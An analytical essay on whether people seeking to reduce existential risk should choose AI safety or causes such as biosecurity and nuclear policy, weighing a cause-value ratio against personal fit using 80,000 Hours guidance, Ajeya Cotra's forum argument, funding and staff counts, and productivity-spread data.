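# Personal fit and comparative advantage in choosing between AI safety and other existential-risk work

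## What is being compared: the choice of cause and personal fit

A biologist who wants to lower the chance of human extinction could work on pandemic defence, for instance on cheap tests for new diseases, stockpiles of protective equipment or better regulation of laboratories. They could also retrain for AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, ranks AI above pandemics on its list of the world's most pressing problems, but it also advises people to find work they will be very good at. These two pieces of advice can favour different jobs for someone with ten years of laboratory experience. *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* reports that 80,000 Hours often encourages people with biology backgrounds to choose pandemics over AI, because they are better suited to that work.

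An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI are the usual candidates. 80,000 Hours' *The world's biggest problems*, a chapter from an earlier edition of its career guide, gives the common reason for putting these risks first, which is that such a catastrophe would also prevent every later generation from existing. If, hypothetically, each generation lasts 100 years and humanity survives another 100 million years, a million generations are still to come. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI from causing such a catastrophe. It includes alignment, which is technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and policy work on how governments and companies should handle AI.

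### The basic rule

The biologist's choice depends on two quantities. The first is the cause gap, G, which equals V_A divided by V_B, where V_A is the value of one extra year of typical work in AI safety and V_B is the value of such a year in pandemic defence.

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines personal fit, f, as a person's long-run productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take that job. Someone with a fit of 2 is twice as productive as the average candidate. The biologist's fit is f_A for AI safety and f_B for pandemic defence, and the fit ratio, F, is f_B divided by f_A.

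A year of the biologist's work is then worth f_A × V_A in AI safety and f_B × V_B in pandemic defence. Pandemic defence is the better choice when

f_B × V_B > f_A × V_A.

Dividing both sides by f_A × V_B, which is positive as long as the work does some good, gives

f_B / f_A > V_A / V_B, or F > G.

For example, suppose G is 5 and the biologist is twice as productive as the average candidate in pandemic defence but half as productive as the average candidate in AI safety. F is then 4, which is less than G, so the biologist would still do slightly more good in AI safety. If they would be only a quarter as productive as the average AI safety candidate, F rises to 8 and they would do more good in pandemic defence. The break-even gap, the cause gap at which a person would do equal good in either cause, equals F in this simple version.

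If the people applying for AI safety jobs are unusually strong, the biologist's f_A is lower for the same ability, and V_A is higher because the typical worker there achieves more. The comparison is fair only if f and V refer to the same group of people. Anyone who takes V_A from the work of elite researchers but measures the biologist against all computer science graduates will overrate the move to AI safety. The rule also assumes that nobody else changes jobs in response. A person's comparative advantage is the job in which they do the most good once other people's adjustments are counted, and it may differ from the job the rule favors.

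### Why the values are marginal and why they multiply

V_A and V_B must be marginal values, meaning the good done by one more worker, not the average over everyone already in the field, because the biologist adds one career to fields that already exist. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) calls the marginal qualifier crucial and frames the question as how a person can have a bigger impact "given how the rest of society spends its resources".

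Childhood vaccination shows how much average and marginal value can differ. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of the 2026 edition of its guide, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since funded those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. An average that included the early successes would greatly overstate the value of the next donation.

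In the same chapter 80,000 Hours judges that returns in a broad field are most plausibly logarithmic. If the total good done is s × ln(R), where R is the resources the field already has and s reflects how large and how solvable the problem is, one more unit of resources adds about s / R. Ten times the resources means a tenth of the marginal value. For two causes this gives

G = (s_A / s_B) × (R_B / R_A).

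The second bracket is relative neglectedness, which compares how few resources each problem receives for its size. G therefore changes as the fields grow or shrink. If AI safety doubles in size while pandemic defence stays the same size, and nothing else changes, G halves. The logarithm is a working assumption, though, and 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may even increase in a field with fewer than about 100 people, where each newcomer can make the others more useful.

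Personal fit multiplies the value of working on a cause because a person who is twice as productive as the average worker accomplishes twice as much. Adding fit to the value of the cause would make good fit worth the same in a trivial cause as in a vital one. 80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* gives an example in which working on a problem where resources go three times as far, through a path that allows three times the contribution, yields nine times the impact. A score near zero on either factor greatly reduces the product, however high the other is. Multiplying is valid only if "productivity" means good done, since a researcher who writes twice as many papers on less useful questions does less than twice as much good.

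80,000 Hours multiplies three factors: how pressing the problem is, how large a contribution the career path allows, and personal fit. The second factor can be very large. 80,000 Hours once advised someone choosing between a senior post in international development policy and a junior job in emerging technology policy. The advisers thought this person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior post, which was also a better fit, and recommended it over AI. Most of that difference comes from the job's seniority, and little of it need come from the person being better suited to development than to technology. When two openings differ in rank or resources, that difference multiplies F. It is worth estimating separately because it depends on the job rather than the person's talent, so a promotion can remove it.

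### The argument for following fit

With these terms the case for letting fit decide can be set out as premises and a conclusion.

1. The good a person does in a job is roughly the marginal value of typical work in that cause multiplied by the person's fit.
2. Between AI safety and the best of the other existential-risk causes, G is moderate: a matter of several times, not of hundreds.
3. In complex jobs some people achieve many times what others do, and one person can be many times better suited to one field than to another.
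4. People can find out which field suits them early enough to act on it.
5. The cost of retraining, and the way other people respond, do not cancel the advantage.

Many people will do more good in pandemic defence, nuclear policy or another existential-risk cause than in AI safety, even if AI safety is the most valuable cause for a typical worker.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and a defender of AI safety will usually dispute the claim that G is moderate. The claim about talent has a less obvious weakness, because large differences in ability between people do not make F large for any one person. A scientist who would be ten times as productive as the average candidate in both fields has a fit ratio of exactly 1, so even a small cause gap is enough to determine the choice. F becomes large when ability is specific to a field, as it may be after fifteen years in a virology laboratory.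 A quick generalist of 22 may have no such experience, in which case fit has little bearing on the choice.

### Two claims from one organisation

80,000 Hours has supported both sides of this comparison. Its home page as of August 2026, *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future*, calls the choice of problem "probably the largest factor" in how big a difference a person can make. But in September 2023, in a public question session that Abigail Hoskin opened under the title *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, an adviser wrote that the spread in personal fit is "often larger than the spread between problems".

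The two statements are compatible if they cover different ranges of problems. The home page addresses a reader who might work on anything. The adviser was answering someone who had asked how often the team steers people away from AI safety, and had just explained that advising mostly serves people already open to the top areas, which include AI safety, biosecurity and global priorities research. The differences in value among those areas are smaller. This reading rests on context, since the adviser did not state the restriction and gave no figures. But 80,000 Hours states the same restriction in its article on fit, where it describes fit as often the most important factor *after* a person has identified some promising paths. Benjamin Todd, the organisation's founder, similarly advised people on the interview programme EconTalk (2026) to shortlist options that would be good for the world and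 fulfilling, then choose among them by asking which they will be best at.

Invented figures again show why the order matters. Suppose the problems open to a graduate range in marginal value from 1 to 1,000, and the graduate's fit for the available jobs ranges from 0.25 to 5, a factor of 20. Across the whole range, the choice of problem matters far more than fit. If the graduate first rules out every problem worth less than 200, the remaining problems differ by a factor of five at most. If fit still varies by a factor of 20 among the remaining jobs, it accounts for most of the difference in value between them. Fit may vary less than that, since the remaining jobs can resemble one another.

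80,000 Hours' published estimates of how much causes differ apply before the list of causes has been narrowed. The organisation estimates that a person who moves from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty might have 10 to 100 times the impact, and that moving on to existential risk might multiply it by another 10 to 100. Together, the two moves might multiply impact by 100 to 10,000. The organisation cites arguments against acting on the largest figures and suggests treating the overall differences between problems as closer to 1,000-fold.

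None of this measures G. The estimate treats existential risk as a single category at the top, so the figures would be the same whether AI safety were worth 1.5 times as much as pandemic defence or 50 times as much. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?* estimates that one person working on a top issue achieves as much as over 100 people working on a more typical one. Its example of a top issue is the risk of a pandemic worse than COVID-19, and its examples of typical issues are education in the developed world and animal shelters. The biologist already works on a top issue, so this ratio is no help in deciding whether to leave. Measuring G requires estimates that compare work on one existential risk with work on another.

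The 2026 edition of the career guide still makes both claims. In its introduction, 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, Todd writes that some problems turned out to have stakes hundreds of times larger than others while receiving hundreds of times less attention. The chapter on choosing a problem calls a move to more pressing problems "the single biggest thing you can do to increase your impact", and adds that the roles available and the person's fit for them also matter. Later, 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* advises that someone with several promising options who is unsure which is best should usually pick the one that suits them best. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* applies this to two existential risks. A person may think pandemic policy more pressing than nuclear policy on average, but a nuclear job with unusual responsibility or a great mentor "might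 trump the average difference". This example is close to the biologist's problem, but responsibility and mentoring are features of the job rather than the person, and neither cause is AI safety.

The new edition also redefines fit as how well a person expects to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field. In a heavy-tailed field, where a small share of people account for a large share of the total, the typical worker produces less than the average. Suppose nine of ten researchers produce one useful result each and the tenth produces eleven. The average is two, so a newcomer who would produce two results is twice as good as the typical researcher but only as good as the average. Since the guide still multiplies fit by the *average* impact of a job, the older definition gives the right answer, and the newer one would overstate fit most in the most unequal fields.

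80,000 Hours goes further in its list of problems than in the guide, telling readers that they "may well" have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits them better, but it gives no data for the figure there. The list is also limited as a source for estimating G because 80,000 Hours has concentrated on the transition to advanced AI since April 2025. It no longer actively investigates unrelated problems and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current.

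### Fit first or value first

Catherine Brewer divides the underlying disagreement into two views, in an essay she calls a meandering first draft and last annotated in March 2026. On View One, people should first narrow their options to causes that look good from an impartial standpoint that takes seriously how many people are affected, then choose among them based on fit, excitement and unusual opportunities. On View Two, people should choose mainly by the marginal return to work in each cause. Fit still matters on this view, but doing good sometimes means accepting less interesting work.

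Brewer gives three reasons for View One. First, thoughtful people with the same starting values have disagreed for years about which cause comes first. This should make anyone less confident in their own ranking, and it suggests that the causes do not differ wildly. Second, caring about a job helps a person excel at it, and because performance in most kinds of work is heavy-tailed, differences of 1 to 10 times in the abstract importance of causes "can easily be outweighed" by how well someone performs compared with others in their role. Third, the future is hard to predict, whereas people are probably right about what they like and what suits them.

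People can disagree about which of two causes is better while all thinking the gap is huge, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the gap is small. Uncertainty does, however, pull the expected values together. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a year in AI safety is worth 10 units and a year in pandemic defence 1, or the reverse. The expected value of each is 5.5, so G is 1 for that person's decision, although in either case one cause is ten times better than the other. With odds of nine to one in favour of AI safety, the expected values are 9.1 and 1.9, and G is nearly 5. Disagreement therefore shrinks the gap much more when it leaves a person evenly split than when it leaves them fairly sure.

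Brewer herself answers the point about caring by arguing that people tend to care about general properties of work, such as close teamwork, technical problem-solving or fast feedback, which many causes offer. If so, enthusiasm will often carry over from one field to another and F will stay near 1. She adds that a person can become world-class by combining two or three skills and reaching roughly the top 5% in each through hard work alone, so a rare passion for one subject matters less. 80,000 Hours warns that people predict their own performance badly, especially when they go by gut feeling, which also weakens her claim that people know what suits them.

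Her main argument for View Two is that it would be a surprising coincidence if the most valuable job were also the most exciting one. No obvious mechanism would make the two coincide, and motivated reasoning explains why people might believe they do. This objection is strong against excitement but weaker against fit. Excitement increases the good a person does only by making them more productive, but fit is one of the two numbers being multiplied, so some association between fit and impact is to be expected. A high estimate of one's own fit for the job one already wanted is still suspicious.

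Brewer does not settle on either view. In some moods she finds View One "clearly false", because following excitement will not always do the most good. In others she thinks people may look further, and do better, when they do not feel coerced into their work, because everyone is still so confused about how to make the future go well.

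## Estimating how much more AI safety work achieves than other existential-risk work

Nobody can observe G directly, because that would mean running history twice, once with an extra AI safety worker and once without. Anyone who wants a figure has to build it from parts. The earlier formula, G = (s_A / s_B) × (R_B / R_A), combines the size of a problem and its solvability in the single term s. Splitting s in two gives three ratios:

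G = (p_A / p_B) × (t_A / t_B) × (R_B / R_A).

Here p is the probability that the cause leads to an existential catastrophe. Tractability, t, is the share of that risk that doubling the field would remove. R, as before, is the people or money already in the field.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a field's workforce reduces risk by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 5% of the risk the field works on. Growing from 100 workers to 200 then removes 5%, or 0.05% per newcomer. Growing from 1,000 to 2,000 also removes 5%, but there are 1,000 newcomers, so each removes only 0.005%. This is why the last ratio has the other cause in the numerator. Differentiating shows that one more worker removes about 1.44 × p × t / R, and the 1.44 cancels when the figure for one cause is divided by the figure for the other.

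Multiplying probabilities in this way treats a percentage point of risk as equally bad in every cause. That is reasonable if each catastrophe would end humanity's prospects, but AI may also affect the future in ways a risk percentage doesn't capture.

### What Cotra's figures require

In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a short forum post from October 2025, Ajeya Cotra argued that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. By generalists she meant people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. Cotra was then a colleague of Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. She put existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the risk from AI is about 12 times the risk from biology (25 / 2), and the ranges allow ratios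 from about 7 (20 / 3) to 30 (30 / 1).

She recommended the move despite that ratio. For a person with equal fit in both fields, F is 1, so biosecurity is the better choice only if G is below 1. Neglectedness and tractability must then cancel the whole risk ratio between them:

(R_A / R_B) × (t_B / t_A) > 12.5.

AI safety might have 12.5 times as many people, with a doubling of the workforce equally useful in each field. Or it might have five times as many people, while a doubling removes 2.5 times as large a share of the biological risk as of the AI risk. The product of these two ratios has to exceed 7 at one end of Cotra's ranges and 30 at the other. She gave no figure for either ratio, but wrote that biology is "a lot more neglected right now" and offers plenty of straightforward work that could remove much of the problem. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially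 outside technical safety. She also said that biology is not her field and that she partly defers to others on the size of the risk.

Her post also makes a separate argument about fit. She thought a switch should appeal most to people with a background in engineering or the hard sciences, and to people who want technical problems with quick feedback but would not suit machine-learning research. People who match either description have a higher F. A materials scientist, for example, can work on respirators or sterilisation equipment, and Cotra considered a biology degree less necessary than people assume. If such a person has an F of 4, they should switch even when G is 3, but that gives a generalist with an F of 1 no reason to do the same.

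Another of her reasons is dissatisfaction with how unclear the benefits of AI work are. This is partly a matter of fit, because frustration makes a person less productive. But if nobody can tell whether a piece of AI policy work does good or harm, its expected benefit is lower for everyone who does it, which also lowers t_A.

### Disputes over the risk ratio

The forecaster Eli Lifland replied to Cotra that percentages of existential risk leave out much of what AI work can achieve. Such work might make a good future better, prevent suffering on a vast scale, or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He also suggested, as a general heuristic, working on whatever will be the dominant influence on the future once people develop it, particularly if that may happen soon. He asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause and allowed for superintelligence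 arriving soon.

Cotra answered that a person who finds these other goals compelling, and is well suited to them, has a much stronger reason to choose AI than most people do. But she wrote that the great majority of generalists in AI work on AI takeover and ordinary misuse, and that their work can be compared almost directly with biosecurity. This answer limits Lifland's objection to certain jobs. If preventing takeover accounts for only a third of the good that a particular AI job does, G for that job is three times what the risk percentages imply. G increases much less for someone who runs operations for a group that tests models for dangerous abilities.

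Cotra said she was largely deferring to Snyder-Beattie on the biological figure, because Snyder-Beattie has similar expectations about superintelligence and had taken them into account. She guessed that the figure included people using AI to design or release pathogens, but excluded a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to take control. Pandemic defences would also help in the second case, so she thought the comparison was somewhat biased towards AI, though not hugely, since bioweapons are only one route to a takeover.

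To use an invented figure, if a tenth of a 25% AI risk involved bioweapons, biodefence would bear on another 2.5 percentage points of risk, and the ratio would fall from 12.5 to 25 / 4.5, or about 5.6. But a capable AI might take another route if this one were closed. If closing it prevented the takeover only one time in five, biodefence would get credit for only 0.5 extra points, and the ratio would be 10.

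In the same discussion, the philosopher David Thorstad questioned the estimate of biological risk. He wrote that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology, that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they feared, and that what he did hear was implausible. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 2%, the ratio of AI risk to biological risk would be 250, and no plausible difference in neglectedness would offset it.

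Snyder-Beattie replied with the example of mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk "if we were unprepared". Mirror bacteria, which nobody has built, would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Researchers worry that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that few natural predators could eat them, so they might spread through soil, water and air. This example answers Thorstad's complaint that people will not name a threat, but it does not establish the 1–3% figure because it includes no probability that someone will build the bacteria.

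Secrecy makes this dispute hard to settle. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* is a post calling for more people to work where AI and biology meet. In its discussion, one participant found the existential case for biological risk not very compelling, and suggested that this may be because experts avoid publishing details an attacker could use. If so, the lack of published scenarios is little evidence about the danger, but outsiders have no way to check the estimates. Someone replied that the case for extinction from misaligned AI is indeed more compelling, but that few people in the field now focus only on extinction and ignore lesser global catastrophes. Anyone who also counts disasters that leave survivors should use a lower risk ratio, since pandemics can kill very many people without killing everyone.

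### Counting the people and the money

The best recent headcount for AI safety is in Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He listed organisations, estimated the relevant staff at each from its website, and arrived at about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By a rough count from 2026, about 160 people worldwide work full-time to reduce existential risk from pathogens, excluding people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job. AI safety therefore has about seven times as many people.

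Neither count is precise. An academic researcher told McAleese that his method misses many people who work on AI safety outside organisations that use the label. His technical list gives Anthropic 40 people and OpenAI 15, and his non-technical list has no entry for Anthropic. The lists also overcount some organisations. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, with 10 staff and with 40, and an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people were relevant. The academic researcher expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, which would make G lower than the published count implies.

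Spending gives a second measure. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants were $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The ratio of AI to biosecurity spending was therefore 5.6 in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, and it will be just under 5 in 2026 if biosecurity grants continue at the same pace and reach a little over $200 million. On these projections, both budgets have grown about sixfold since 2024, so relative neglectedness at this funder has hardly changed since before Cotra wrote, although an extra dollar now buys less in either field.

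The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, leans further towards AI. Of the $34 million it recommended in grants in 2025, 86% went to AI and 7% to biology, a ratio of about 12 to 1, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

The table combines these ratios with Cotra's risk estimates, using the simplifying assumption that the two causes are equally tractable.

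| Measure of resources | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio | G at the midpoint risks | G across Cotra's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, 2025–2026 | 1,100 | 160 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 1.0–4.4 |
| Largest funder's grants, 2025 | $351m | $65m | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.2–5.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $29m | $2.4m | 12 | 1.0 | 0.5–2.4 |

On these figures, a typical year in AI safety achieves about one to two and a half times as much as a typical year in biosecurity, if a doubling would be equally effective in both. Although the risks differ twelvefold, a modest difference in fit could reverse this gap. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, a ratio of only 3. With the staff ratio of 6.9, this makes G about 0.4, so the average worker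 would do more good in biosecurity.

Using average instead of marginal value would raise G in the first row from 1.8 to 2.5. Starting from one person, AI safety has doubled about 10.1 times to reach 1,100 people, and biosecurity about 7.3 times to reach 160. The average value is the good done by all of a field's doublings divided by its present headcount. The average includes more early doublings for AI safety than for biosecurity, and a newcomer cannot repeat them.

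### Matching the definition to the doubling

Older figures strongly favoured AI safety work. 80,000 Hours used to report that AI alignment received under $100 million a year, about 100 times less than the $10 billion for pandemic prevention, and McAleese counted only about 300 technical researchers in 2022. A hundredfold advantage in neglectedness, combined with Cotra's risk ratio, would make G 1,250. Those figures are now only of historical interest, partly because AI safety has grown so much. But the $10 billion also covered pandemic prevention in general, not just work on the worst biological catastrophes, for which the same article cites Greg Lewis's quality-adjusted estimate of about $1 billion a year.

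Total biosecurity spending can differ by a factor of thousands depending on how biosecurity is defined. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 estimate made in no more than 40 hours, put spending on preventing and responding to disease outbreaks at about $130 billion a year. Philanthropy supplied about $1 billion of that, and about 4% of this $1 billion, or $40 million, went to priorities connected with existential risk. The largest donors, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, mostly support disease surveillance, basic research and vaccines. The author expected the figures to be accurate within a factor of two or three for a given definition of biosecurity, and within a factor of about five when the definition is also uncertain.

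Either total can go into the formula, provided that t describes a doubling of that same total. Another $130 billion a year might remove most of the risk from pandemics, whereas another $40 million would remove much less. Combining the $130 billion total with the effect of a $40 million doubling would therefore understate the value of biosecurity more than a thousandfold. The narrow total leaves out general vaccine research and surveillance, which also help against engineered diseases. If that work has already achieved the easiest reductions in risk, doubling the specialised field removes less risk, and t_B should be lower.

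The same question applies to AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and what each expects to give, which adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another, and one funder's total includes money for other causes. The sums also leave out governments. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Including this money increases R_A and reduces G.

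AI safety funding may grow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much new philanthropic money might reach the field over the next decade. It starts from another author's estimate of roughly $370 billion in assets that could support $37–100 billion of giving a year across all causes, then narrows it by how easily donors can sell their holdings, how fast they give and which causes they choose. If AI safety funding grows faster than biosecurity funding, G will fall, so for a biologist who expects to spend three years retraining, the ratio at the end of that period matters more than the one in the table.

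### What another doubling would remove

Tractability is the part of G with the least evidence. Supporters of biosecurity point to physical measures that would work against many pathogens at once. The 2026 post *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* reports an estimate that protective equipment, "biohardening" (making buildings safe against airborne germs), detection and medical countermeasures could remove almost 95% of the biological risk, and identifies a shortage of people as the main constraint. The estimate assumes that all these measures are deployed, so it doesn't measure the effect of the next doubling.

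To convert one into the other, suppose that biosecurity would need five doublings to get there, from 160 people to about 5,000, and that each doubling would remove an equal share, 19% of the present risk. With the staff ratio of 6.9 and Cotra's midpoints, G is below 1 if doubling the number of people in AI safety would remove less than about 10% of the AI risk. If biosecurity needed ten doublings, the threshold would be about 5%. The number of doublings is invented, but the exercise replaces a vague question about tractability with a more definite one, whether another 1,100 people in AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from, say, 25% to 22.5%. At equal fit, someone who thinks they would has a case for choosing AI safety, even if biosecurity is as tractable as its supporters believe, while someone who expects a reduction of half a percentage point would do better to choose biosecurity.

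This calculation can easily count neglectedness twice. Cotra's remark about straightforward work waiting to be done is partly about neglectedness, because easy projects remain available when few people have worked in a field. The formula avoids the overlap only because t refers to a doubling. People more naturally ask what another hundred workers would do. Suppose a hundred more in each field would remove 5% of the biological risk but only 1% of the AI risk. Those estimates already reflect the different sizes of the two fields, so G is 12.5 × (1 / 5), or 2.5. Dividing this by the staff ratio of 6.9 as well gives 0.36 and wrongly reverses the recommendation.

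Comparing a narrow problem with a broad one is also misleading. Only about ten people work full-time on policy to prevent mirror life, which makes it look far more neglected than AI safety as a whole, but some small parts of AI safety also have only a few workers. A fair comparison is between the best opening in each cause or between the two causes overall. In a field of only ten people, the returns to additional work may not be logarithmic.

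### Nuclear risk

The gap between AI safety and nuclear work is much less certain, because the risk estimates disagree more and governments supply most of the money. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01% over the next century. Ord's estimate was 0.1%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 0.55% chance that nuclear war would reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.07%. The main dispute concerns nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. 80,000 Hours thinks this could kill billions, but that some people would very probably survive.

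Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* reports that philanthropists spend only about $45 million a year on reducing nuclear risk, less than half of it on the work most relevant to catastrophe. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest funder, withdrew in 2020, and nobody fully replaced its money. The US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments together spend about $10 billion, which it counts as $1 billion because so little of it aims at preventing large-scale nuclear war. At a salary of $50,000, that $1 billion would pay for about 20,000 workers, whereas three of the largest non-governmental organisations have about 70 staff between them.

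The next table shows how G depends on these choices, again assuming equal tractability. It uses the $1.85 billion in AI safety philanthropy expected for 2026.

| Source of the risk estimates | Risk ratio | G counting only nuclear philanthropy ($45m) | G counting governments' nuclear work ($1bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord for both risks | 100 | 2.4 | 54 |
| Cotra for AI, 80,000 Hours for nuclear war | 2,500 | 61 | 1,350 |

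The second row combines different people's estimates, which can exaggerate the gap. A forecaster who is strict about what counts as existential will give low numbers for every cause, so dividing a generous forecaster's estimate by a strict one's makes the ratio too large. Ord's row avoids this problem. The last column overstates G in both rows because it counts government spending on nuclear risk but not on AI. Even so, only one of the four figures is below 50, and that figure depends on treating a nuclear charity's work as separate from what diplomats and defence ministries do. This is sometimes correct. For instance, private donors can pay for informal talks between rival powers when official channels are closed, which governments cannot easily do themselves.

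80,000 Hours still describes nuclear risk as probably less neglected than AI, but that comparison dates from when it put AI philanthropy at "at least $50 million". Philanthropic funding for AI safety is now about 40 times that for nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours also argues that nuclear war would be one of the most pressing problems even without the existential risk, because it estimates about a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear war will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The risk ratios in the table are too high for anyone who gives weight to those deaths apart from the existential risk.

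### Why the gap depends on the role

All these figures describe a typical year of work, but few people are choosing between two typical years. By McAleese's counts, technical AI safety grew from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. If returns are logarithmic within each kind of work and nothing else changed, one more technical researcher achieves half as much as in 2022, and one more person in policy or advocacy achieves a fifth as much. Some of the non-technical growth may come from a more thorough search, and rising concern about AI could have made governments more willing to listen, which would raise t_A for policy. Still, the numbers are consistent with Cotra's advice, which she gave to generalists, not machine-learning researchers. G is probably higher for a strong technical researcher than for an operations manager.

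For grantmakers, the difference in impact between AI safety and other existential-risk work depends mostly on the grants available. Coefficient Giving says that each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk team is responsible on average for more than $10 million a year, that many direct over $50 million in their first year, and that its biggest constraint is people rather than funding. The team covers AI and biosecurity. Someone who could take either post would have a large budget in both, so the comparison depends on how much good the next grants would do in each field and how much better this person would choose them than the rest of the team would. The number of people working in each field matters less here than the supply of good unfunded projects.

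Donors face a different gap, which matters for people considering earning to give (taking a job for its income in order to donate part of it). In nuclear policy, good proposals exceed the money available. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes a joint call for projects that drew nearly 500 applications. The funders considered more than $68 million worth of proposals promising but awarded only $5.4 million, about 8% of that amount. In AI safety and biosecurity, the largest funder has money but lacks people to direct it. Donations may therefore be relatively more valuable in nuclear policy, and skilled work in the other two fields. An engineer who thinks nuclear risk is underfunded could reasonably work in biosecurity and donate to nuclear projects.

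Timing affects policy roles most. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. An arms-control specialist with good contacts might achieve more in the next two years than in an ordinary decade, or almost nothing if neither government is willing to talk. 80,000 Hours adds that well-meant nuclear policy can backfire, because persuading a country to renounce nuclear retaliation could make a conventional attack on it more likely. An estimate for a job like that can start from the typical value of a year's work in the cause, but it has to depend mostly on what the person could do in that particular post.

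## How much people in the same job differ in what they produce

The spread of output within a job sets a rough limit on how large F can be. A cause gap of 2 determines which field to choose if everyone in a job produces about the same amount, but it matters much less if some people produce five times as much as others, because one person's fit can then differ several-fold between fields.

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Daniel and Todd gathered evidence from economics, psychology and the study of science on people's past output. They found that the top 1% of people account for anything from a few per cent of total output to over 80%, depending on the job and the measure.

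### Ordinary jobs, research and startups

*How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's summary of the review for 80,000 Hours, says that in many regular jobs the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of all output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. Both figures appear to be nearly twice what the data support. The data come from *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990), which found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs such as mail carrier, 32% in medium-complexity jobs such as cook and 48% in high-complexity jobs such as physician. These figures are corrected for measurement error and for the fact that employers hire only some applicants. Output in sales jobs varied considerably more.

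On a normal curve, the best tenth of workers are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. In a medium-complexity job, each of them would produce 1 + 1.75 × 0.32 = 1.56 times the average, so together they would produce about 16% of the total, not the 31% given in the review. For low-complexity jobs, the same calculation gives 13%, while the review gives 27%. Across both job types, the top 1% would produce 1.5–1.9% of the total, not 3.0–3.7%. The review's own percentiles support the lower figures. They put even the best applicant in 10,000 for a medium-complexity job at 2.2 times the median, so the top 1% cannot average 3.7 times the mean. Daniel and Todd warned that they had not checked their spreadsheets thoroughly. Bakadesuyo's *How good are the best?*, a blog post drawing on an older 80,000 Hours article, also fits the lower figures. It reports that the top 10% in high-complexity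 jobs produce 80% more than average, which is 18% of output.

Research output is more unequal. The best-described sample in the review comes from Sinatra and colleagues, who studied 2,887 physicists using more than 450,000 papers published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010. In the model they fitted, the top 10% wrote 24% of the papers and received 34% of the citations, and the top 1% received about 7% of the citations. The sample includes only physicists who had published at least ten papers over at least twenty years, so it excludes those who left after a doctorate, as someone choosing a career now could easily do.

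Startup outcomes are far more unequal still. Among companies funded by Y Combinator, a programme that invests in new firms, the top 1% held over 80% of the total value. In separate data, about three-quarters of founders ended up with nothing. However, these figures reflect each company's whole team, market and timing as well as its founder.

### From shares to a single measure of spread

Shares of output are hard to compare with G, which is a ratio, but they are easy to convert into ratios if output is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, measures how unequal output is among people in the same job.

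Write a person's output as e^(σX), where X is their position on a standard normal curve. To find how much of the total comes from people above some cut-off z, weight each person by their output. The weighting shifts the whole normal curve up by σ, so the share of output from people above the cut-off is

Φ(σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For the top 10% of people, z is 1.28. If σ is 0.5, they produce Φ(−0.78), or 22% of output. If σ is 1.28, they produce Φ(0), or half.

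Average output on this curve is e^(σ²/2). Dividing a person's output by the average gives their fit:

f = e^(σX − σ²/2).

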